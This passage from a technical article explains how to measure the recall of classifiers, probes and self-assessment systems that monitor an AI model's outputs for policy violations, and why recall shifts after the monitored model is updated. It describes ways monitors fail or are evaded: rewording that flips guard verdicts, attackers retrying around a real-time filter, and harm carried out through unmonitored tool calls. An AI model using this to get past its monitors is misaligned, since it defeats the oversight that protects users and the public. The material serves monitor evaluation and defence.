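This error affects the false-positive rate much less. The 90 violations that only the tested classifier caught would count as false alarms, but a 1% false-positive rate means about 10,000 false alarms in a million conversations, so removing those 90 barely changes the rate.

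Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In August, it also flagged more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse linked to a single customer. If self-assessment were compared with reference labels that had missed such conversations, finding them would not count in its favor.

### When the reference flags harmless text

The reference can also flag harmless conversations, which lowers the measured recall of a classifier that correctly doesn't flag them. Suppose the reference flags 1,000 conversations, of which 700 are violating and 300 are harmless. The tested classifier flags 90% of the violating ones (630) and 10% of the harmless ones (30). Its relative recall is 66% (660 of 1,000), although it caught 90% of the violations. A perfect classifier would score only 70%, because it would flag none of the 300 harmless conversations.

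Errors of this kind can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose a second classifier flags 75% of the 700 violating conversations and 80% of the 300 harmless ones. It catches fewer violations and raises many more false alarms than the first, but its relative recall is 76.5%, over ten points higher.

False flags in the reference matter most when violations are rare. In a million conversations with 1,000 violations, a reference with 95% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate flags 950 violations and 4,995 harmless conversations. A classifier that flags 90% of those violations and 10% of those harmless conversations has a relative recall of 23%.

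Having people confirm the reference's flags removes this error but doesn't find the violations the reference missed. The two errors often have opposite effects and may cancel out, but a developer can't tell from the relative recall alone whether they do.

### Why models make the same mistakes

How much the reference classifier's misses distort relative recall depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the classifier being tested. In the next table, the reference and three tested classifiers each catch 700 of 1,000 violations.

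| Tested classifier | Caught among the reference's 700 | Caught among the other 300 | True recall | Relative recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the reference's | 490 | 210 | 70% | 70% |
| Same base model as the reference | 630 | 70 | 70% | 90% |
| Built for different harms | 420 | 280 | 70% | 60% |

A developer who chose by relative recall would pick the second classifier, which adds least to what the reference already catches.

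Classifiers that share training data tend to share errors because they learn from the same wrong labels. If the annotators overlooked a type of scam, the classifiers will probably all learn that it is acceptable. A shared base model has a similar effect even when the fine-tuning data differ. If the base model was trained on little text in some dialect or about some branch of chemistry, classifiers built from it may all fail to recognise violations in that dialect or field.

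Training one model on another's labels produces even more overlap, because the training rewards agreement. 凤凰网 notes that Claude can't learn to spot violations that its teacher doesn't recognise. If the reference labels behind the 78% came from the teacher, or from a similar model given the same rules, the figure partly measures how well Claude learned to imitate the teacher. The 94% for high-priority conversations could be inflated further, because the training rewarded priority scores close to the teacher's.

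When Anthropic removed all the cyberattack examples or all the fraud examples from the training data, recall on the missing kind of harm hardly fell, staying at 80% to over 90% for fraud. This is good evidence that Claude's self-assessment generalises to harms outside its training examples. It is weaker evidence on whether Claude shares blind spots with the model that supplied the test labels, because any violations that model overlooked would not count as misses.

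In a test of four model sizes, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. Larger models are probably better at judging harm, but they may also resemble the reference more closely. Comparing the smallest and largest models with expert labels would separate the two explanations.

Self-assessment has another source of shared error, because the same model writes the response and judges it. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a small separate classifier lacks the larger model's understanding but is at least isolated from whatever persuaded that model to cooperate. When self-assessment was tested as a real-time filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, a reduction of about a third. 凤凰网 attributes this to attackers seeing which requests the filter blocked and trying again.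 That explanation supports using self-assessment for offline review, where attackers get no such feedback, but the test doesn't rule out the explanation implied by O'Shei's argument, that whatever persuaded the model to cooperate also affected its judgment.

Agreement between systems can also grow without any improvement in recall. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. If developers train those classifiers on self-assessment's flags and then use the classifiers as references, relative recall will rise partly because the references were trained to match self-assessment.

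### How well model graders match experts

The best test of a model's labels is to compare them with experts' labels. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) did this at RAND, an American research organisation, in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. They compared five ways of setting up an autograder, a language model that scores open-ended answers, on four collections of answers that experts had graded. They used one collection, HarmBench, to test whether autograders could detect successful attacks on a model's safeguards. The other three covered essays and biology.

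The simplest method, giving the model a single rubric, worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline autograders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria or having software rewrite the prompt generally worked worse. For safety labels, this suggests putting the whole policy in one prompt, as Berlin and Swanda did to get their models to agree.

In several cases, the single-rubric autograder matched or beat nonexperts while using less than a thousandth of the time and money. But Dev and colleagues call their human comparison a small, preliminary pilot, and it covered essays and biology questions, not harmful responses. They advise developers to validate autograders against domain experts before deploying the autograders.

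Their measure of error also differs from recall. Normalised mean absolute error is the average distance between the autograder's score and the expert's, as a share of the scale. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful, experts score those 1 and the rest 0, and a grader scores everything 0. Its mean absolute error is 5%, but its recall is zero. A low average error therefore doesn't show how often the grader recognises violating responses, which a developer needs to know.

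Anthropic uses its own models to grade Claude's responses in safety evaluations, with human review as an additional check. According to Business Standard, the company warned in a post on 13 November 2026 that model graders can miss harmful information and give higher scores to longer responses and to models from the grader's own company. They may also rate a response as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow.

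That last mistake affects recall directly. Suppose a response warns that phishing is illegal and then includes a convincing phishing e-mail. If the grader labels it acceptable, a classifier that flags it is marked as producing a false positive, while a classifier that also accepts it is not penalized. A grader that prefers the company's own models could also miss violations if it is more lenient with responses from a related model.

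According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the same post recommends validating AI graders against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty. Anthropic had also introduced a benchmark called TASTE in August, in which the tested model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. This result shows little about the accuracy of harm labels, because judging proposals for AI safety research, the task in TASTE, is more a matter of taste than applying a written policy is.

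### Checking a model's labels with a sample of expert labels

A developer can use a validation sample to correct the recall figure, as well as to check whether a grader is good enough. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 responses from high-risk traffic without using the classifier's flags to choose them. A model labels 3,000 of them as violating. The classifier flags 2,600 responses, including 2,400 of the 3,000 labeled as violating, so its relative recall is 80%.

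Experts then label a random 500 of the 10,000 without seeing either system's verdict.

| Expert label | Model label | Responses | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | Violating | 140 | 112 |
| Violating | Acceptable | 20 | 4 |
| Acceptable | Violating | 10 | 8 |
| Acceptable | Acceptable | 330 | 6 |

The experts labelled 160 responses as violating, and the classifier had flagged 116 of them. Its recall in the sample is therefore 72.5%, not 80%.

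The table also shows that the model was more likely to miss violations that the classifier had missed too. The model recognised 112 of the 116 violations that the classifier caught (97%), but only 28 of the 44 that the classifier missed (64%). A developer who measured the model's recall only on all violations together would get 87.5% and would not know that it was much lower on the responses that matter for counting misses. The 64% is based on only 44 responses, so its 95% interval is wide, from 49% to 76%.

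The experts have to read some of the responses that both the model and the classifier label acceptable, because 16 of the 500 responses were violations that neither had found. Sending experts only the responses on which the two systems disagree would save money, but those 16 would go unread. Eight responses that both systems wrongly flagged would also still be counted as violations, and estimated recall would be 82%.

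### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with imperfect medical tests. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula that estimates how common a disease is from the share of people who test positive and the test's known error rates. For a model that labels responses:

estimated prevalence = (q − f) / (r − f)

Here q is the share of responses that the model labels violating, r is its recall and f is its false-positive rate. In the example, q is 0.30, r is 140 / 160 = 0.875 and f is 10 / 340 = 0.029. The estimate is (0.30 − 0.029) / (0.875 − 0.029) = 0.32, so the pool holds about 3,200 violating responses, compared with the 3,000 that the model labeled violating.

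The formula works only if r is greater than f and both rates apply to the responses being counted. A developer who ignores the second condition can make a recall estimate worse. Suppose the developer applies the overall error rates to the 7,400 responses that the classifier did not flag. The model labelled 600 of these violating, so the formula gives

7,400 × (600 / 7,400 − 0.029) / (0.875 − 0.029) ≈ 450 misses

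With 3,200 violations in total, recall would be about 86%, which is further from 72.5% than the uncorrected 80%. The expert sample implies 44 / 500 × 10,000 = 880 misses. The correction failed because the model's recall on the classifier's misses is 64%, not 87.5%. Error rates measured separately on the unflagged responses give the right number, but the developer then has fewer expert labels for estimating each rate.

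The formula is also unreliable when violations are rare, because almost all the responses that the model labels violating are then false alarms. If one response in 1,000 is violating and the model has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it will label 1.089% of responses violating. If the developer estimates the false-positive rate from 5,000 acceptable responses and finds 50 false alarms, the 95% interval for that rate is 0.76% to 1.32%. The formula gives a prevalence of 0.37% at the low end of that interval, nearly four times the true value, and a negative prevalence at the high end.

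### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the expert sample to measure the error in the model's count directly. Give each violating label the value 1 and each acceptable label the value 0. Then for a pool of N responses:

estimated violations = model's count + N × average of (expert label − model label)

The average is over the responses that the experts labelled. In the example, the model missed 20 violations and raised 10 false alarms in a sample of 500:

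estimated violations = 3,000 + 10,000 × (20 − 10) / 500 = 3,200

The developer then makes the same correction for the violations that the classifier caught. The model counted 2,400 of these. In the sample, it missed four violations that the classifier had flagged and wrongly labelled as violating eight harmless responses that the classifier had flagged:

estimated catches = 2,400 + 10,000 × (4 − 8) / 500 = 2,320

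Estimated recall is 2,320 / 3,200, or 72.5%. The experts' labels alone give the same estimate here because the sample happens to match the pool exactly, but adding the other labels makes the estimate more precise.

| Method | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels treated as correct | 80% | 79% to 81% |
| 500 expert labels alone | 72.5% | 65% to 79% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 72.5% | 69% to 76% |

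The first interval is the narrowest, but it excludes the experts' estimate because it accounts for sampling error and not for the model's labelling mistakes. Labelling more responses with the same model would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the experts' estimate. The developer would need about 1,600 expert labels to match the precision of prediction-powered inference without using the model's labels.

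The method requires the expert sample to be random, or to have known chances of selection, as in the sampling designs for live traffic. The same model with the same prompt also has to label both the pool and the sample. The model doesn't have to be accurate, and its errors can be related to the classifier's. The method treats the experts' labels as correct, so any mistakes they make affect the estimate, and experts disagree about some responses.

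Prediction-powered inference helps little when the model's mistakes outnumber the violations. At one violation per thousand responses, 10,000 responses contain about ten violations, and a model with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flags about 100 responses. The simple version above then has about ten times the variance of an estimate from expert labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable, but here its variance would be only about 7% lower than with expert labels alone. The method helps most where violations are fairly common or the model raises very few false alarms. Neither condition holds in low-scoring traffic, which contains many of the hardest misses.

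### Labels from models, labels from people

A model can label a million responses, enough to compare languages, types of harm and days that a human sample would be too small to separate. It also applies the same prompt to every response and isn't affected by fatigue. But this consistency is useful only when the model's labels are correct. When 50 people label responses, some of their individual mistakes cancel out, whereas a model that misapplies one clause of the policy may repeat the mistake throughout the dataset.

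Privacy can be a stronger reason to use a model, because some customers don't allow the developer to read their conversations. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's service for spotting misuse spread over several requests, is for such customers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic receives information such as the category of harm and the status of a case, but not the text of the conversations.

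Reviewing flags alone doesn't measure recall, so the team could also label a small random sample of unflagged conversations and send Anthropic the totals. Prediction-powered inference needs only counts like those in the table of 500 responses, so no conversation would have to leave the customer's storage. The totals would be less reliable if teams interpreted the policy differently or were reluctant to report their own colleagues. Having each team label a few conversations written as tests, with labels already settled, would show how closely it follows the policy.

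Expert labels are most useful where a model's knowledge is doubtful and a miss would do serious harm. A chemist may recognise the missing step in making a weapon in a response that several models label as ordinary chemistry. Experts are few, so a developer should reserve some of their time for randomly chosen responses that neither the classifier nor the model flagged, even though nearly all of these will be harmless.

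## Why recall changes when the monitored model changes

Replacing the monitored model can raise or lower an output classifier's recall, even if the classifier's weights, policy and threshold stay the same. Recall is the share of violating responses in the traffic that the classifier catches, and the new model writes a different mix of violating responses, which may be easier or harder to catch.

### Recall as a weighted average

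Suppose a developer sorts violating responses into kinds. Let w_k be the share of violating responses that are of kind k, and r_k the classifier's recall on that kind. Then:

overall recall = sum over kinds of w_k × r_k

A model update changes the shares w_k. It may also change r_k if the new model's responses of kind k are harder or easier to recognise than the old model's.

Suppose a classifier catches 98% of blatant violations and 60% of subtle ones, whichever model writes them. The new model writes a tenth as many blatant violations a day as the old model and three-quarters as many subtle ones.

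| Kind | Recall | Old model writes | Missed | New model writes | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 98% | 800 | 16 | 80 | 2 |
| Subtle | 60% | 200 | 80 | 150 | 60 |
| All | | 1,000 | 96 | 230 | 62 |

Overall recall falls from 90% to 73% because the update to the monitored model removed most of the easy cases, which had raised the average. The classifier recognises each kind of violating response exactly as well as before, and about a third fewer violating responses get past it.

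Precision falls further. If each model writes a million responses a day and the classifier flags 1% of the acceptable ones, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day with either model. Correct flags drop from 904 to 168, so precision drops from 8.3% to 1.7%. A reviewer who used to find one violation in every 12 flags now finds one in every 60, and could easily conclude that the classifier had broken.

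A worse model can raise the classifier's recall. If an update raised blatant violations to 4,000 a day and left subtle ones at 200, recall would rise to 96%, but misses would also rise, from 96 to 160 a day. A developer comparing two models therefore needs the number of misses as well as recall.

Both parts of the average can change at once. Suppose the better-behaved model's subtle violations are also harder to spot, so that the classifier catches only 50% of them. Recall is then 67%. Writing the new values as w′ and r′, the change splits into two sums:

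change in recall = sum of (w′_k − w_k) × r_k + sum of w′_k × (r′_k − r_k)

The first sum is a fall of 17 percentage points caused by the new mixture, and the second is a fall of about 6.5 points caused by lower recall on subtle violations. Only the second means that the classifier has become worse at detecting the same kind of violation. But the split depends on how finely the developer sorts the responses. If "subtle" covers both veiled threats and flawed chemistry advice, a shift from one to the other will look like a fall in recall on subtle violations.

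### Fewer violations, from different requests

Models differ widely in how often they write violating responses and in which requests lead to them. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, seven open-weight models each answered the same 6,000 requests. The share of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. Of these requests, 509 got a harmful answer from at least one model, including 159 from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven.

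If a developer replaced Llama 3.1 8B, which had a violation rate of 1.7%, with Gemma 3 27B, the number of violating responses to these requests would rise from about 100 to about 370. At least 270 of the new violations would be answers to requests that the old model had handled safely, so recall measured on the old model's violations would be weak evidence of how well the classifier detects most of the new ones. The larger model had the lower rate in the Llama and Qwen families, but the largest Gemma model had the highest rate in its family, so a larger model isn't reliably safer.

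These rates also affect precision. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 86% on Gemma 3 27B's responses and 58% on Qwen 2.5 14B's.

Refusal training probably removes blatant violations first, because it teaches a model to recognise requests that sound malicious. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to refuse, received two requests for the same details about setting off fireworks material from a distance. It refused the one that sounded more suspicious and fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise.

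Violations that remain after this kind of training tend to follow innocent-looking requests. This makes them harder to detect for an exchange classifier, which uses the request as a clue. The effect on a classifier that reads only the response is less certain, because the instructions in the response may be just as explicit as before.

### Partial answers instead of refusals

OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently from o3. Refusal training had taught earlier models either to comply in full or to decline. Yuan and colleagues describe "safe-completion" training, which teaches the model to choose among a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out the details someone would need to cause harm, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each response to a safety-related request gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1:

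reward = h × s

A clear violation has a safety score of 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because it helps nobody. Suppose a general overview scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while an overview with slightly too much detail scores 0.8 and 0.7. Multiplying helpfulness by safety gives nearly equal rewards of 0.60 and 0.56. More of the remaining mistakes of a model trained this way would plausibly be slight violations.

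Their measurements fit this. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grading model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models differ in more than their safety training, but harm also became less severe in a controlled comparison where only the safety training differed.

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the moderately or highly harmful responses and 70% of the milder ones. Its overall recall would be 81% on o3's mix of harmful responses and 74% on GPT-5's, though it would still catch 95% of the more harmful responses from either model. Yuan and colleagues graded responses with a reasoning model and human reviewers but didn't score a separate output classifier, so these recall figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

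Partial answers can also raise the false-positive rate. A bare refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" contains nothing for a classifier to flag. Under OpenAI's revised policy, however, a question about how car thieves work may get a broad overview of well-known methods, which shares much of its vocabulary with a violation. This kind of training is also used outside OpenAI. *ALTSTEER* cites a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

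An exchange classifier can also misjudge a new model's responses if it has learned to treat a harmful request as strong evidence of a harmful response. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, researchers fine-tuned five classifiers on requests and responses together, then hid the responses. Four of the five still had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.38 to 0.51, when guessing would give about 0.04. With the responses visible, they reached 0.65 to 0.71. Those four had partly learned which requests tended to get harmful answers from the seven models in the study. If a new model answers the same requests safely, they may flag some of its answers because of the request alone. The fifth classifier, Llama Guard 3, scored 0.05 without the response and 0.89 with it, so it should be less prone to flagging safe answers for this reason.

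A rule based on refusals is even more vulnerable to a change in the monitored model. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a competition entry that labelled a model's reasoning trace unsafe if the request was harmful and the trace contained no recognisable refusal. The entry came third, with an F1 of 0.66, but the rule would count every safe partial answer to a harmful request as a violation.

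### Changes of wording

Two models can express the same content in different words, and guard models are sensitive to the wording. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. At a cut-off of 0.5, it would label the second refusal unsafe. If an update made that sentence the monitored model's standard refusal, the guard model could raise a false alarm every time that refusal appeared.

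Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hateful language. It then paraphrased each answer several times and discarded any paraphrases that it judged to have changed the meaning. The researchers counted how often at least one paraphrase reversed the guard model's verdict.

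| Guard model | Reversed when first confidently unsafe | Reversed when first confidently safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 0.49% |

"Confidently unsafe" means that the original had a safety probability of at most 0.25, and "confidently safe" means at least 0.75. The difference between the columns suggests that rewording reduces a classifier's recall more than it increases false alarms.

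The left-hand column overstates the risk from any one rewording, because it counts a response as reversed if any of its paraphrases reverses the verdict. If each response had ten paraphrases and each had an independent 6.7% chance of reversing the verdict, half of the responses would have at least one reversal. The values also seem to come from small groups, since 75.0% and 60.0% could be three of four and three of five. Some reversals may be corrections, because the researchers didn't check whether the original "unsafe" verdicts were right. A language model asked to rephrase something hateful may also soften it and then not detect the change.

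More extreme style changes also caused false alarms. When the researchers had responses rewritten in styles such as legalese and pirate talk, the larger Llama Guard relabeled as unsafe 6.5% of the responses it had confidently labeled safe, and the larger Granite Guardian relabeled 18.9%.

### Changes of style, length and language

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measure recall more directly in *Know Thy Judge*. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 labelled responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. A person labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and nearly all the labels matched. The table gives recall, calculated from the published miss rates. The HarmBench classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to score the HarmBench benchmark.

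| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 88% | 86% | 76% | 64% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 52% | 48% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 96% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| WildGuard 7B | 98% | 98% | 98% | 88% |

Each of the 50 harmful responses accounts for two percentage points of recall. WildGuard's drop in recall amounts to five responses and could partly be chance, but the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more stories than originals. Llama Guard 3's recall held steady in every style, but it raised more false alarms on stories, 18% compared with 12%. This is consistent with its poor result in the paraphrase study, which counted the worst of several rewordings. A developer can't assume that all guard models will react to a new style in the same way.

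The effect of response length on recall depends on how the classifier combines its token scores. Suppose the same 100-token harmful passage appears in a 500-token response and a 2,000-token response, and that its tokens score 0.9 while all others score 0.1. A classifier that averages the scores gives the short response 0.26 and the long one 0.14, so with a threshold of 0.2 it catches only the short one. A streaming classifier that acts on its highest score would catch both, but its false-positive rate rises with length. If every 100 tokens of harmless text have a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, the rate is about 0.5% for 500-token responses and 2% for 2,000-token responses.

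Language mostly affects recall by changing each language's share of violations. A guard model may always have been weak in Arabic, but this barely affects overall recall while the monitored model writes poor Arabic and few people use it in that language. Suppose recall is 90% in English and 60% in Arabic. If a better model attracts Arabic speakers and the Arabic share of violations grows from 2% to 20%, overall recall falls from 89% to 84%.

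### Actions instead of prose

A model working as an agent can cause harm through commands and calls to other software while writing little or no harmful prose. Zhang and colleagues describe a case from late 2025 in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. The model carried out most of the operation on its own.

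A classifier trained on chatbot answers is poorly suited to judging an agent's actions. Reading a configuration file, listing the accounts on a server and copying a folder are routine steps for an administrator, and they may be harmful only because of their order or because the agent lacks permission. This resemblance between harmful and routine actions also caused most of the false alarms in Snowflake's review of agent sessions.

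The classifier may not receive the model's actions as input. Suppose it reads only the final message to the user and catches 90% of violations there. If an update moves 30% of all violations into tool calls, which the classifier does not receive, recall over everything the model does falls to 63%. Recall measured on a test set of written answers would still be 90%. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* covers only single questions with prose answers, so it provides no evidence on how much recall a classifier loses when a chatbot becomes an agent.

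People also ask more capable models for different things. Zhang and colleagues argue that better coding, reasoning and autonomy make each new model more useful to malicious actors. Hacking can therefore make up a larger share of violations even if the new model is no more willing to help with it than its predecessor.

### Classifiers built on older models' responses

A classifier's training data, like the main English test sets, often comes from older models, so a newer model may write in ways that the training data doesn't cover.

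*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* gives a rough idea of how much it helps to train a guard model on responses from the models it monitors. The researchers scored two guard models on the seven models' responses, first using the guards as downloaded and then after fine-tuning them on other responses from the same seven models. The test set had about 249 harmful responses.

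| Guard model | Recall as downloaded | Recall after fine-tuning | Precision as downloaded | Precision after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.6% | 87.6% | 17.4% | 74.9% |
| WildGuard 7B | 73.5% | 75.9% | 50.1% | 57.6% |

After fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 caught about 107 more harmful responses and WildGuard about six more. The training fitted both classifiers to the study's definition of harm as well as to the seven models' writing, so the gains can't be attributed to familiarity with the writing alone. Llama Guard's low precision before fine-tuning suggests that its definition of harm differed greatly from the study's. WildGuard's small gain is mildly reassuring because it gives little sign that unfamiliar writing had greatly reduced its recall.

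Performance fell more sharply on new data in the competition entry mentioned above. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* reports that a supervised classifier, XLM-RoBERTa, scored 0.834 on validation data of the same kind as its training set and 0.448 on the shifted test set. The team attributes the drop to features that worked only on the original data.

### Few direct tests

The cleanest test would give several models the same requests, run one classifier on all their responses and report its recall for each model. Few studies do this. The study of chatbots for colonoscopy patients comes close. Its judge caught a smaller share of errors from o3 than from the other two models, but these were medical errors, not breaches of a harm policy.

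In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini reversed some of its correct verdicts when a reply's presentation changed but its harmful content did not. It reversed 8% of them for replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but 39% for replies from Vicuna-13B, an older open model.

The seven-model collection could be used to test directly whether recall changes with the model, because it records which model wrote each response, but the researchers report recall only for all seven together. Even if they reported it for each model, some would have too few violations for a precise estimate, especially the models developers most want to deploy. At a violation rate of 1.5%, Qwen 2.5 14B would give about 15 harmful responses to the 1,000 test requests. If a classifier caught 13 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 62% to 96%.

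### Simulated drift in a probe's inputs

If an old and a new model wrote the same response, a text classifier would give both the same score, but a probe might score them differently. A probe reads activations, and the new model's activations for the same words can be different.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated a change in the monitored model. They ran 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, through two Qwen models, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. They used the activations at each comment's last token as its embedding, scaled to a length of 1. They trained a logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe, on the original embeddings. Then they froze the classifier and altered the test embeddings in steps. They tried random noise, a shift in one fixed direction and a rotation.

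The area under the ROC curve (AUC) started between 85% and 90%. It fell by less than 5% when the size of the change, σ, was below 0.01, but at a σ of 0.028 it was 49.75%, no better than guessing. The abstract reports the collapse at a σ of 0.02, which it describes as about 1° of drift, or 2% of the embedding's length.

The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a developer who watched only that average would have little warning. Confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of the classifier's errors. Noise can push a score far past the decision boundary. For example, a toxic comment with a logit of 2 has a score of 0.88. If noise subtracts 5, the logit becomes −3 and the classifier is 95% confident that the comment is harmless.

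The 2% figure is misleading for random noise. Sahoo and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of σ to each of the 896 coordinates in the base model's embeddings, so at σ = 0.02 the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60. That is 60% of the embedding's length and turns it by about 31°. The 2% figure fits only the fixed shift, and the result for that shift is hard to explain. The researchers report an AUC of roughly 50% for all three kinds of drift at the largest setting. But adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same constant to every score of a linear classifier, which leaves the ranking and therefore the AUC unchanged, and rescaling the embeddings afterwards should make little difference.

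The paper lists several open questions, including how large the drift is in real updates and whether the failure is specific to logistic regression, the only classifier tested. The texts were people's comments, not models' responses. The paper's claim that instruction training makes toxic text harder to separate is also weak, because the instruction-trained model had 4 billion parameters and the base model 0.6 billion, so size could explain the difference.

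### What real updates do to probes

Real model updates seem to leave a probe's ranking of requests largely intact. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained to reason using text generated by DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053 across two test sets.

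In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, the activations for individual requests turned by about 16° to 38°, similar to the 31° caused by random noise in the simulation. But noise moves each text's activations in a different direction, which mixes the two classes, while further training seems to move the activations of related texts together, which keeps the classes apart.

After the monitored model changes, a probe can rank prompts almost as well as before but flag far more harmless ones at its old threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a later public version. Across 18 comparisons covering 16 updates, AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but in the worst case the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The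 rate at least doubled in ten of the comparisons and fell by half or more in one.

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless and violating responses both follow bell curves with the same spread, and the developer sets the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. If an update to the monitored model then moves every score up or down by one standard deviation, recall at that threshold changes even though the probe still ranks the responses in the same order.

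| Effect of the update | False-positive rate | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 90% | 99.5% |
| All scores rise | 9.2% | 99% | 99.5% |
| All scores fall | 0.04% | 61% | 99.5% |

The last row is the dangerous case because false alarms fall along with recall, so the classifier appears to have improved. If this probe were the first stage of a cascade, the whole system's recall could not exceed 61%.

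Shire and Kim found that the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores accounted for most of the real changes in the false-positive rate. A model based on these two numbers matched the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 preregistered comparisons (90.5%), and in 17 of the 22 where the rate had changed (77.3%).

Some evidence is less favourable to the ranking. Shire and Kim cite a study by Duan in which fine-tuning often lowered a frozen probe's AUC enough to make the probe stale. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that fine-tuning can make a probe outdated, and reports that standard probes withstood updates less well than probes anchored to a set of reference texts. Shire and Kim tested probes on prompts, as did Tsatsos. A probe applied to responses is affected by the same change in activations and also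 by changes in what the model writes.

### When the update replaces the classifier too

With self-assessment, the monitored model judges its own conversations, so an update changes both the responses and the classifier. Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as the models do. BusinessToday reports that the system runs on every Claude model released since Fable 5, but the published figure of 78% relative recall is for Fable 5. The figure could differ for a later model that writes different violations, judges them differently, or both. Scoring the old and new models on the same stored conversations would isolate the change in judgement.

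The table shows how each change in the monitored model is likely to affect four types of classifier. Researchers have directly tested few of these combinations, so many entries are inferences from how the classifiers work. "Text classifier" here means one that reads only the response.

| Change in the monitored model | Text classifier | Exchange classifier | Probe | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
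| More refusals | Recall follows the new mixture; precision tends to fall | Same, and the remaining violations may follow innocent-looking requests | Same as text classifier | Same as text classifier |
| More partial answers | More borderline cases, both violating and acceptable | Same, with extra false alarms if it relies on the request | More borderline cases | More borderline cases, judged by the model that wrote them |
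| New wording, style or length | Recall or false alarms can change | Same, though the request is unaffected | Can change through the activations | Unclear, since the model's style and judgement change together |
| Actions instead of prose | Misses actions that it doesn't receive or wasn't trained on | Same, but the request may help to explain an action | Can read activations during actions, but needs training on them | Can use the whole conversation, including earlier actions |
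| Same text, different internal activations | No effect | No effect | Scores shift, and the threshold may no longer fit | The classifier itself has changed |

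## Re-checking the classifier after a model update

The same new model can affect two classifiers differently, so a developer can't rely on results from someone else's classifier. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) collected eight language models' responses to the same 6,795 harmful requests, then counted how often a classifier reversed its verdict when retrieved documents were added to the request. Gemma 7B's responses produced the fewest reversals for Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most for gpt-oss-20b. The only reliable check is to run the classifier on the new model's own responses, and developers can do much of this before release.

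### Replaying old requests before release

1. Draw a sample of recent conversations. Some should be random, because the new model may give harmful answers to requests that the old one handled safely. Others should be requests that led to violations before, since a random sample will contain few. Record each one's chance of selection so that the results can be weighted.
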